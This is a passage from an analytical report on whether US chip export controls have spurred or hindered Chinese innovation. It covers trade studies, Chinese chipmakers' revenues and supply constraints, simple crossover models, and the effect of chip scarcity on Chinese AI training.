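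The import figures probably overstate the rule's effect. The comparison firms had by definition bought none of the 59 categories before 2007, so their purchases of these goods could only rise, while some of the other firms would have stopped buying them even without the rule. The estimated fall of 89.5% also looks high for a licence rule aimed at military users. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, estimate that Russian imports of sanctioned goods fell by 55% after February 2022, when Western countries banned them outright. When Liu and colleagues compared products instead of firms, they again found declines, but most were statistically weak. If the rule reduced imports by less than estimated, such a large research response would be harder to attribute to it.

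The 361% increase for suppliers is the least reliable number. The tax records that show who sold to whom begin in 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that companies that were suppliers in 2014 had also been suppliers in earlier years. A company that invented a substitute in 2010 and won customers with it would be in the sample, but one that tried and failed might not be. The increase also started from a very low base, with applications on controlled technologies rising from about two to about nine a year for every hundred suppliers. The suppliers' R&D spending did not clearly change.

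Two other explanations remain possible. Officials kept the 59 categories mainly because of their military value, and Beijing may have begun funding more research in those fields around 2007 for reasons unrelated to the rule. The two groups' patenting followed similar paths before the rule, but that doesn't rule out a funding programme that started at the same time. The affected firms may also have hired engineers away from the comparison firms, which would widen the gap between the groups even if China as a whole did no more research than before.

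### Firms on the Entity List

Later studies examine the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The US government used it sparingly against Chinese firms until 2018 and then added hundreds, including Huawei in 2019. Economists disagree about how these listings affected innovation.

*Technological Decoupling*, a 2024 World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, compared firms that joined the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent records. Listed firms filed 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer when patents are weighted by later citations. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such partners filed more. This may be because firms with American partners lost their co-inventors, while the others mainly gained a reason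 to replace what they could no longer buy.

Liu, Ruan and Zheng reach the opposite conclusion in a draft they mark as very preliminary. They report that listed firms, their Chinese suppliers and other firms that imported the same products all increased R&D and patenting. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) cite several more studies that found increases among listed firms.

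Some of those increases may come from how the studies measure research. A common measure is R&D spending divided by total assets, which rises if a firm shrinks while its research budget stays the same. Hayakawa and Yang tested the two parts separately for companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. In the year of listing, assets fell by about 6% and R&D spending did not clearly change. Government subsidies rose by about 23%, which may have protected research budgets. However, the fall in assets did not appear under another method, and the data followed firms for only about a year after listing, while a new research programme could easily take longer to appear.

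Huawei, the usual example of a company that sanctions made stronger, shows why growth in R&D spending alone is weak evidence. Hayakawa and Yang report that its R&D spending rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. That is growth of about 19% a year before the listing and 12% after it. Huawei did spend a larger share of its revenue on research, but its revenue had fallen sharply.

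Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, measured the damage to business over a longer period. They estimate that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, without making firms less solvent. The analysis covers only the 149 of 1,227 listed Chinese firms that had enough data, including at least three years of accounts after listing. Firms that collapsed sooner were excluded, so the results are weak evidence of how many survive. Even so, a company that loses half its revenue will struggle to keep paying for research unless the state helps.

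The results agree better on what happens along a supply chain. Cao and colleagues used patent citations to trace which fields of technology build on which. When Washington sanctioned firms in one field, Chinese firms patented modestly more if they worked in fields that the sanctioned field builds on, and less if they worked in fields that build on it. Liu, Ruan and Zheng describe a similar result from Han, Jiang and Mei, who also used patents to measure how far US and Chinese technologies have separated. If AI follows this pattern, controls on chips and chipmaking would encourage invention among Chinese toolmakers while holding back the AI developers who need the chips. The 2007 study fits this pattern less well, because the companies that used the controlled goods also patented more.

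American companies have also brought fewer new ideas to China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American applications to the Chinese patent office fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields compared with other fields. Part of this drop may only mean that companies don't bother to protect inventions in a market where they can no longer sell them.

### From ball bearings to AI chips

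None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 controls. Like the 2007 rule, those controls cover products instead of named firms, but they took away more of what firms need to invent substitutes. The 2007 rule covered products that made up only about 6% of China's imports from the United States, and a firm that lost its supply of American lathes could still buy most other equipment. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* explains that the 2022 controls were meant to stop China from buying high-end chips, from making them with Western design software and machines, and from building such machines with Western components. In the arithmetic above, controls this broad raise the value of a substitute and lower the chance of inventing one.

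The goods also differ in how hard they are to make. Some of the 2007 products were difficult, especially jet engines, but many companies around the world could already make bearings and headphones. Liu and colleagues report average effects and don't show which products firms learned to replace, so the increase could have come mostly from the easier ones. ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are harder to copy than almost anything on the 2007 list. Cao and colleagues found that sanctions reduced patenting less in sectors where China was already close to the United States, which is a reason to expect a weaker response in lithography than in, say, telecommunications equipment.

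Patents are also a poor measure of success in chipmaking. An inventor can patent an idea without being able to manufacture it, which requires a factory to repeat hundreds of steps with very few defects. Xiong and Chen argue in a conference abstract that patenting by Chinese high-tech firms surged under the controls, but that the firms gained only limited economic returns and technical independence.

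A firm can innovate successfully and still be worse off than it would have been with imports. Under a control, a factory that would have bought a foreign lathe accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre might instead hire engineers, file ten patents and build a lathe accurate to a hundredth. It would do more research but make less precise parts than if it had imported the lathe. It would catch up only if its engineers could keep improving their lathe faster than foreign suppliers improved theirs. For AI chips, that would require China to outpace companies that are themselves spending heavily on research.

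Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose after the United States restricted its own sales to China. Chinese factories with foreign machines have less reason to invent replacements, but they also have better resources to work with. Some apparent induced innovation in Chinese chipmaking may therefore result from continued imports.

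### Earlier embargoes

In some historical cases, blocked trade clearly led to new industry. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade kept British goods out of France. The economist Réka Juhász, whose 2018 study Liu and colleagues cite, found that French firms responded by adopting mechanised cotton spinning and that the effects on industry lasted. But spinning machines already existed, so French firms did not have to invent them.

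China has caused innovation abroad by restricting exports. In 2010 it cut its export quotas for rare earths, metals that many advanced products need in small amounts. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found that industries outside China that depended on rare earths then innovated more and exported more. Manufacturers can't easily replace rare earths with other materials, so they had a strong incentive to use less of them. The increase in exports is better evidence than a count of patents, because it shows that the firms had products to sell. But the chip controls withhold machines, whereas China withheld a raw material and the affected industries kept their factories, machines and engineers. The rare earths case is more like that of AI developers, who may respond to a shortage of chips by writing software that needs fewer of them.

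The Soviet Union had the same incentive to replace Western technology for four decades and never caught up. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom, which restricted goods including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, cites the historian of Soviet technology Philip Hanson, who concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But he was judging his own programme, and the CIA soon found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

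*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes most of the Soviet failure to an economy that couldn't make good use of the technology it did obtain. The Soviet Union got plenty through smuggling, including the Japanese and Norwegian machinery used to make the quieter submarine propellers that American analysts discovered in 1987. Chinese companies are much better at learning from foreign technology and selling what they develop, so the Soviet case probably understates how well they can respond. Almost none of the firms in the 2007 study were state-owned, and a company that replaced a missing import could keep the profits, whereas a Soviet factory manager had much less to gain.

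## How controls pay for chipmaking in China

Chip controls can finance Chinese chipmaking by shifting sales to Chinese suppliers. A company that can no longer import Nvidia's chips buys Chinese ones, and the designer that sells them spends part of the revenue on better designs and larger factory orders. The factory adds production lines, often with state help. As it makes more chips, its engineers learn which steps cause defects, and the yield (the share of chips that work) rises. Each working chip then costs less to make, which helps attract more customers.

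Sales figures from 2026 leave little doubt that the money is reaching Chinese chipmakers. It is much less clear that the money can buy enough chips, because Chinese companies still lack the best chipmaking machines and the fastest memory.

### From lost imports to new factories

IDC, a market research firm, counted shipments of about 2 million AI chips to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026. Baptista and Pan (2026), in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, put Nvidia's share at 34%, or 678,000 chips, and Huawei's at 28%, or 572,000. Alibaba's chip-design unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nvidia had shipped about 1.2 million chips in the same months of 2025, so its shipments fell by more than half a million, while its competitors' combined shipments rose by slightly more than that. The number of chips supplied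 to China therefore did not fall, but their total computing power may have, because the chips differ in performance.

These figures contradict the claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero. Jensen Huang made this claim while running Nvidia and criticising the American rules, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's China market share fallen to zero* (2025). IDC doesn't specify which Nvidia chips it counted, so its total may include smuggled ones, which Huang would have had no reason to count.

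Huawei has done somewhat better than most outsiders expected. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) collected estimates of 200,000 to 400,000 finished chips for the whole of 2025, but IDC counted more than 300,000 shipped in the first half of 2025 alone. For 2026, CFR's middle scenario was one million chips and its highest was two million. If Huawei ships as many in the second half of 2026 as in the first, it will reach about 1.1 million. But some of these chips may not be Chinese-made. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and Huawei may still be using them up.

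The research firm TrendForce gives a much higher forecast of 5 million high-end AI chips shipped by China in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 2 million for the first half, which includes foreign chips, unless the two firms define an AI chip differently.

The shift in demand has brought Chinese chipmakers a lot of revenue. Huawei's AI chips earned $7.5 billion in 2025, and the company expects about $12 billion in 2026 based on orders already received, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The table gives other companies' latest quarterly results, from Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), City News Service's *Hygon Posts 38% Surge in Q3 Profit on Domestic Chip Demand* and Lianhe Zaobao's *季度营收远低于预期 中国晶片制造商寒武纪产能受限拖累增长* (2026).

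| Company | Business | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT | Memory chips | 118.7 billion yuan | +613% |
| SMIC | Foundry | $3.19 billion (about 21 billion yuan) | not given; +6% on the previous quarter |
| Hygon | Processors and AI chips | 5.9 billion yuan | +45% |
| Cambricon | AI chips | 3.5 billion yuan | +105% |
| Moore Threads | AI and graphics chips | 1.55 billion yuan | +1,774% |
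| MetaX | AI and graphics chips | 1.5 billion yuan | +367% |

CXMT, by far the richest company in the table, owes little of its growth to the controls. It makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and an industry analyst in Global Times' *CXMT's nine-month revenue surges over 700%* (2026) names rising world memory prices as the main cause of its growth. Much of the other companies' growth also reflects a worldwide boom. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026) cites an industry forecast that global chip sales will rise 90% in 2026.

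The AI chip designers depend more directly on Nvidia's absence, and single orders can be very large. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026). Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan a card in September. At that price, the order would cost about 40 billion yuan ($6 billion), half of what Huawei expects to earn from all its AI chips in 2026.

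Some of the revenue goes into research. Hygon spent 1.8 billion yuan on research and development in the third quarter, 49% more than a year earlier and nearly a third of its revenue. If Huawei spent the same share of its AI chip revenue on research, it would spend just under $4 billion in 2026.

The state probably still contributes more. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) cites an estimate of $150 billion in public funding for the chip industry since 2014–15, or roughly $14 billion a year. Private investors now contribute too. CXMT, which relied on government money to enter the business, raised 66.6 billion yuan (about $10 billion) by selling shares in Shanghai in July (The Korea Times, *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, 2026).

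Much of this money ends up at SMIC, China's leading foundry, which makes Huawei's processors. SMIC's factories are running near capacity, and Chinese customers provided 90.8% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to increase production at the 7- and 5-nanometre nodes fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030. Huawei is adding two factories of its own.

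More production should then improve yields. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work, so a factory that raises its yield from 30% to 60% halves the cost of each working chip. CXMT has done this with ordinary memory, and its chief executive credits better yields and fuller factories for lowering its costs. But SMIC still gets far fewer working chips from a wafer than TSMC does with comparable processes, and nobody outside the company has published a reliable figure.

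### What money cannot quickly buy

SMIC's main handicap is lithography. Without EUV machines, a factory has to print its finest patterns with DUV light, which is too coarse to do it in one exposure. The factory therefore splits the pattern into several exposures and aligns each with the previous one. Every extra exposure takes machine time and can introduce errors, so the factory produces fewer wafers and more of the chips fail.

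This has kept Huawei's main AI chips at about the 7-nanometre level. Nvidia last used that node for the A100, released in 2020. CFR compared the two companies' published plans in December 2025 and found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's. It projected a seventeenfold gap by the second half of 2027. Huawei has since moved its Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. CFR had expected the 960 series to be Huawei's first to outperform Nvidia's H200, so Huawei could pass the H200 several months earlier than CFR predicted if it can make the chip in quantity.

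China is also trying to build its own lithography machines. Global Times reports that machines from Shanghai Micro Electronics have processed more than 10 million wafers, but these are "dry" DUV machines, which are simpler than the immersion machines SMIC needs for advanced chips. CSIS mentions a report that former ASML engineers have assembled an EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, partly from components of older ASML machines. Even if the machine works, China can't equip a whole industry with machines that depend on salvaged parts.

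High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is at least as serious a problem. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CFR, estimated that Huawei could have had as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only enough HBM to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November 2026. Huawei sells chips with HBM under its own brand but does not disclose who makes the memory.

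CXMT has repeatedly fallen behind schedule. It planned to mass-produce HBM3, which its Korean competitors have already moved beyond, in the first half of 2026. In April, ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT was still ordering only enough material for samples. By October, it was preparing limited production of the newer HBM3E with yields of 20% to 30%, according to unnamed sources in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. The market leader, SK Hynix, achieves around 70%. If processing costs were equal, a working stack from CXMT would cost 2.3 to 3.5 times as much as one from SK Hynix. The sources also said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT's decision to go ahead anyway suggests that Chinese AI chipmakers badly need the memory.

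Until CXMT can supply HBM, these companies buy it on the grey market for several times what foreign buyers pay (Mint, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*). Huawei raised the quoted price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% within two months, and smaller competitors made similar increases. *Huawei-Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, cites a Bloomberg source who says the 950DT now costs about as much as Nvidia's far more powerful B200.

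These prices make revenue a misleading measure of progress. If Huawei sells the same number of chips for 30% more, its revenue grows by 30% but China gets no extra compute. Part of the increase also goes to middlemen and foreign memory makers instead of Chinese engineers.

Demand for Cambricon's chips exceeds supply. Its third-quarter revenue doubled but was little more than half of the 6.26 billion yuan analysts had forecast. Lianhe Zaobao attributes the shortfall to limited manufacturing capacity and a lack of memory. SMIC's co-chief executive expects computing chips to remain scarce beyond mid-2028.

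### Demand from one set of rules, scarcity from the other

Chip controls send customers to Chinese AI chipmakers, while equipment controls limit how many chips those companies can make. With both in force, much of the extra demand raises prices instead of output, which is roughly what happened in 2026.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that without the equipment controls, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC, and CXMT would have had a better chance of making HBM. SMIC was due to receive its first EUV machine in 2019, before American pressure led the Dutch government to block the sale, and the article argues that it would have bought many more. This is informed speculation, since SMIC might have struggled with EUV as other chipmakers have. But Huawei's growth behind a trade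 barrier is no evidence that the controls as a whole have helped it, because it might have grown faster with fewer protected customers and better factories.

Equipment controls do help Chinese toolmakers, by giving them the same kind of protected market that chip controls give Huawei. CSIS's strongest evidence of localisation is in toolmaking. Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied about 10% to 15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China. Their share was 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. It reached 40% in etching and in depositing thin films, two steps that a factory repeats many times for each chip. CSIS believes that most of these machines went to factories making older types of chip, so the increase hasn't helped AI chip production much so far. Toolmakers that learn on older processes may be able to supply more advanced ones later.

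The equipment controls were also weaker in practice than on paper. Bonnet and colleagues, economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024. They compared products that Washington had restricted with unrestricted ones, and exports to China with exports elsewhere. After the restrictions, American chip exports to China fell by 21%, but American equipment exports did not clearly change. Equipment exports to China from other producing countries rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan, and Singapore's exports rose too.

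The size of that increase is uncertain. It is only 23% by another of their methods, which gives small trade flows as much weight as large ones. Some of the purchases were probably stockpiling, because Chinese chipmakers could see that Japan and the Netherlands were about to introduce controls as well. The trade categories are also too broad to distinguish machines for advanced chips from machines for ordinary ones. The exports included no EUV machines but must still account for some of the growth in Chinese chipmaking since then.

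### When Beijing refused the H200

If this funding depends on American controls, loosening them should reduce it. The US government loosened them in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China.

CFR argued at the time that this would be a serious mistake. It estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A rough calculation supports this. CFR cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, which has about the same processing power as an H200. Three million H200s would therefore equal about five million 910Cs, more than four times the number Huawei is on course to ship in 2026.

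The three million was CFR's assumption, and by May Washington had approved fewer than 880,000 chips. But if all of these had been H200s, they would still have been equivalent to almost 1.5 million 910Cs, which is more than Huawei's likely shipments for the whole year.

Beijing turned these chips down. According to CSIS, it encouraged companies to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to cap imports. Companies also had to ask for approval before importing the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. Brookings blames Beijing's objections for the lack of sales to the ten Chinese companies that Washington had cleared, but American demands to monitor how customers used the chips may also have been an obstacle. *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* (2026), a brief Finance.ua article, mentions these demands but gives no details.

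The refusal counts against one of CFR's predictions. When Beijing rejected an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20, CFR called this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better ones. Washington then offered a chip with over six times the H20's processing power, and Beijing still kept it out. Beijing may have been waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but more likely it had decided that protecting domestic chipmakers was worth a shortage of compute.

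Beijing's earlier behaviour suggests that American controls contributed to its decision to protect Huawei. AI Frontiers reports that China legally imported around a million Nvidia chips in 2024, so Beijing was still tolerating dependence on Nvidia two years after the controls began. By 2026, Washington had banned a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules and then allowed it again, and China had better domestic chips to protect. Both changes probably influenced the decision. The ban and its reversal fit Castro's argument that a control does lasting damage because customers expect it to return.

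If Beijing keeps Nvidia's chips out even when Washington allows their sale, loosening the controls now would take few customers away from Huawei, which weakens the case for doing it. That could change if Washington allowed sales of Blackwell chips, which Beijing would find harder to refuse.

### How much would have happened anyway

The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the export controls of October 2022. Its first large investment fund for chips spent about $20 billion, and a second phase worth $28 billion began in 2019. The industrial plan Made in China 2025 set a target for domestic chips to meet 70% of the country's demand by the end of 2025. CXMT was founded in 2016. Between 2014 and 2025, China's capacity to make older types of chip grew four times as fast as world demand for them, although the controls hardly affected those chips.

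Some growth after 2022 also came too soon for the controls to have caused it. Bonnet and colleagues report that China's share of world chip production rose sharply during 2023, and they attribute the increase to earlier industrial policy. Factories take years to build, so companies must have planned most of the new capacity before the October 2022 rules.

But subsidies had not persuaded Chinese customers to buy advanced Chinese products. According to CSIS, officials pressed companies for decades to use domestic chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. Domestic chips still met only about 30% of demand in 2025, far short of the target. Chinese toolmakers had received state support since 2014 but still had a small share of the market in 2021. The controls changed this by making foreign suppliers unreliable. Companies that turned to Chinese products could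 then give the manufacturers fault reports and repeat orders, which a subsidy alone does not provide.

CSIS concludes that the controls have "clearly accelerated" localisation. This is convincing for tools, because sales had been weak for years despite the subsidies and took off soon after the controls began. However, CSIS's analysis has no comparison group, and the controls were not the only change. In 2024 the government reportedly ordered telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The AI boom also began within weeks of the October 2022 rules, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese AI chipmakers would have gained from the boom even with Nvidia in the market, although Nvidia would have taken most of the sales.

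CXMT's profits and the spread of ordinary chip factories are therefore weak evidence of the controls' effects. Sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools are better evidence that the controls increased demand for Chinese products. The study of the 2007 rule also found that firms did more research after losing imports.

### When domestic chips would make up for lost imports

A simple example with invented numbers shows how long it could take for faster domestic growth to make up for the lost imports. Suppose that domestic factories make 2 units of compute in year 0. Without controls, China also imports 10 units a year, and domestic output grows 30% a year because Nvidia has most of the customers. With controls, imports fall to 1 unit, and domestic output grows 80% a year. The supply in year *t* is then:

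without controls: 10 + 2 × 1.3ᵗ

with controls: 1 + 2 × 1.8ᵗ

| Year | Without controls, steady imports | Without controls, imports growing 50% a year | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 17.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 25.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 38.1 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 15.7 | 56.3 | 22.0 |
| 5 | 17.4 | 83.4 | 38.8 |
| 9 | 31.2 | 405.6 | 397.7 |
| 10 | 37.6 | 604.2 | 715.1 |

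If imports would have stayed at 10 units a year, the controls increase China's annual chip supply from year 4 onward. Chips last for several years, so the total acquired since year 0 also matters. That total becomes higher with controls in year 5, when it reaches 88.5 units, compared with 85.5 without them. On these assumptions the critics are right, and the controls backfire fairly soon.

But without the controls, imports would probably have grown during an AI boom. If they had grown 50% a year, annual supply under the controls wouldn't overtake supply without them until year 10, and cumulative supply wouldn't until year 11. If domestic output under the controls also grew only 50% a year, it would never catch up, because imports would start from a much larger base and grow just as fast.

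Assuming that imports grow 50% a year is cautious, because CFR projects that the number of chips Nvidia makes will grow that fast, and each generation is also more powerful. Domestic growth of 80% is realistic for now, since Huawei's shipments rose by up to 90% in the year to mid-2026, but it would have to continue for a decade and multiply output more than 350 times. SMIC's plan to produce half a million advanced wafers a month by 2030 implies roughly that growth rate for the next few years. SMIC would still need the machines to process those wafers, and Huawei would need HBM for its processors.

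If 2022 is year 0 and imports would have stayed steady, the crossover would come in 2026. CFR's estimate suggests that it hasn't happened, because three million H200s alone would have exceeded what China could make until at least 2028. Free trade would probably have brought in more than that, because three million H200s would be about 9% of the compute that Nvidia produces in a year, and China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If imports would instead have grown 50% a year, the crossover would come in 2032, and only if Chinese factories kept growing at their current rate until then.

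## Whether chip scarcity speeds or slows AI training in China

Export controls could make China's chip industry grow faster and still slow the country's development of AI models, because developers train on the chips they can get now. A shortage gives engineers a strong reason to look for methods that need less compute, but it also leaves them less compute for testing those methods.

### How developers save compute

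One way is to use only part of a model at a time. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. The chips skip the arithmetic for the other 880 but must still hold them in memory, so this saves processing power but not memory, which China also lacks.

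Long texts are expensive for a different reason. A standard model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows roughly with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" compares each token with a selection instead. The company's V4-Pro model reportedly needs only 27% as much computing power on long texts as its predecessor, according to Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?*

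Chips also work faster on shorter numbers. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Nvidia's A100 can perform four times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones. Shorter numbers take up less memory too, but rounding too far makes a model worse.

Better networking helps because a large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers spread it over many chips that exchange results and sit idle while they wait. Huawei sells "supernodes" that join hundreds of its weaker chips with fast links. Its CloudMatrix 384 rivals Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system on some measures, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, but it costs about $8 million and uses more of China's scarce chips.

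Tencent, the owner of WeChat, combined several of these methods in Hunyuan-Large, which it released in November 2024. It trained the model on H20s, the weakened chips that Nvidia could then still sell in China. Gupta and colleagues conclude that hardware controls are futile because better software can defeat them, but their case is weaker than it looks. They put the H20 at three quarters of the performance of an H100, while RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts its computational performance at less than a sixth, which fits CFR's comparison of the H20 with the H200. Tencent therefore probably needed several times as many chips, or several times as long, as it would have with H100s. The main tools it used also did not come from scarcity. Google introduced the 16-bit number format, and Microsoft wrote the software that split the model across chips.

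Other methods did come from Chinese laboratories. In his testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) credits DeepSeek with sparse attention and Moonshot with another way to process long texts more efficiently. He thinks efficiency is much more central to research in China than in the United States, "largely out of necessity". But he attributes that necessity to a lack of money as well as to the controls. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese developers would therefore have had a reason to economise even without the controls.

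### What a shortage costs

RAND and Anthropic both point out that a laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer of the experiments that lead to better methods. It also cannot test ideas at the scale where some of them first fail.

China's final training runs are also smaller than those in the US. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking each took around 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which it marks as speculative, are 6.6 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶. If these estimates are right, GPT-5 used at least 15 times as much compute as either Chinese model, and Grok 4 used more than 100 times as much. China also has fewer places to do a very large run. According to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest data centres but has only about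 7% of the computing power of the largest American one.

Serving users takes chips away from training. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3, and in October it apologised for limiting how much customers could use an updated version. DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot since mid-November, partly by limiting the length of the documents it will read, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that the company was moving compute to training. These limits reduce revenue and also leave developers with less information from deployment, which they use to improve their next models.

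Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the same newspaper that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of compute. Most of that period came before the November 2026 rule. Scarcity is supposed to make these engineers more inventive, so their complaints are fairly good evidence that it also holds them back.

### Why a better method does not replace missing chips

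Anthropic's point that efficient methods favour whoever has more chips assumes that rivals can copy the methods. American laboratories can often copy Chinese methods, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of them. American companies publish less, so Chinese developers often have to rediscover methods that American companies already know.

A better method therefore makes up for a shortage only as long as rivals don't have it. RAND puts the general rate of progress at a halving, about every eight months, of the compute needed for a given level of performance. Suppose a developer has only 1/*k* as much compute as the leader but learns every method at the same time. If its stock of chips never grows, it will match the leader's present model after

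8 × log₂ *k* months.

If its compute also doubles every year, the wait falls to about 4.8 × log₂ *k* months.

| Leader's compute advantage (*k*) | Wait with better methods only | Wait if own compute also doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 4 | 16 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 27 months | 16 months |
| 15 | 31 months | 19 months |

Zakaria's estimates imply that the United States has about 15 times as much compute as China can reach, not counting foreign chips already in China. Chinese models trail American ones by much less than 19 months, partly because no American developer can use all the country's chips to train one model, and partly because Chinese developers can learn directly from American models.

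DeepSeek's V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4. At the same rate of halving every eight months, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen to about a sixth in that time. Epoch estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is also a difference of about a factor of six. V3 is the better model, so DeepSeek did beat the trend, but much of the saving that shocked investors in January 2025 could have been expected from ordinary progress.

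Efficient methods matter more if the concern is an absolute level of capability rather than America's lead over China. A method that halves the compute needed for a dangerous model lets a country with half as many chips build it. Once the method is published, American developers can also reach that level sooner. So if scarcity does make Chinese engineers more inventive, the controls could cause the first developer to reach the dangerous level earlier, even while they keep China behind.

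### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek, the usual example of success under scarcity, had more chips than that description suggests. In December 2024 it reported that training V3 had cost $5.6 million, and the next month it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. According to RAND, DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the October 2022 rules, yet it matched the performance of the banned H100. The US banned the H800 in October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought it legally for only about a year. Before the controls, the company had also acquired 10,000 A100s, which formed the first cluster of that size in Asia. RAND suggests that experiments on those chips may have contributed to DeepSeek's efficient methods.

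DeepSeek also trained R1 on Nvidia hardware, according to Business Today. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports that the company has acknowledged using Nvidia chips without saying whether any were under an export ban. Neither model shows what the company could have done under strict rules. H20s would have given DeepSeek 6.7 times less processing power per chip.

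DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that "the embargo on high-end chips" is the company's main constraint. He would gain from looser controls, but he also had a reason to keep quiet, since supporters now quote him as proof that the controls work.

DeepSeek has since moved gradually towards Huawei. Huawei says DeepSeek used its chips for part of the training of V4, released in April 2026. In June, the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model after pre-training, the stage in which it first learns from an enormous body of text. Pre-training needs many more chips working together without interruption, and the leading Chinese laboratories have continued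 to rely on Nvidia for it.

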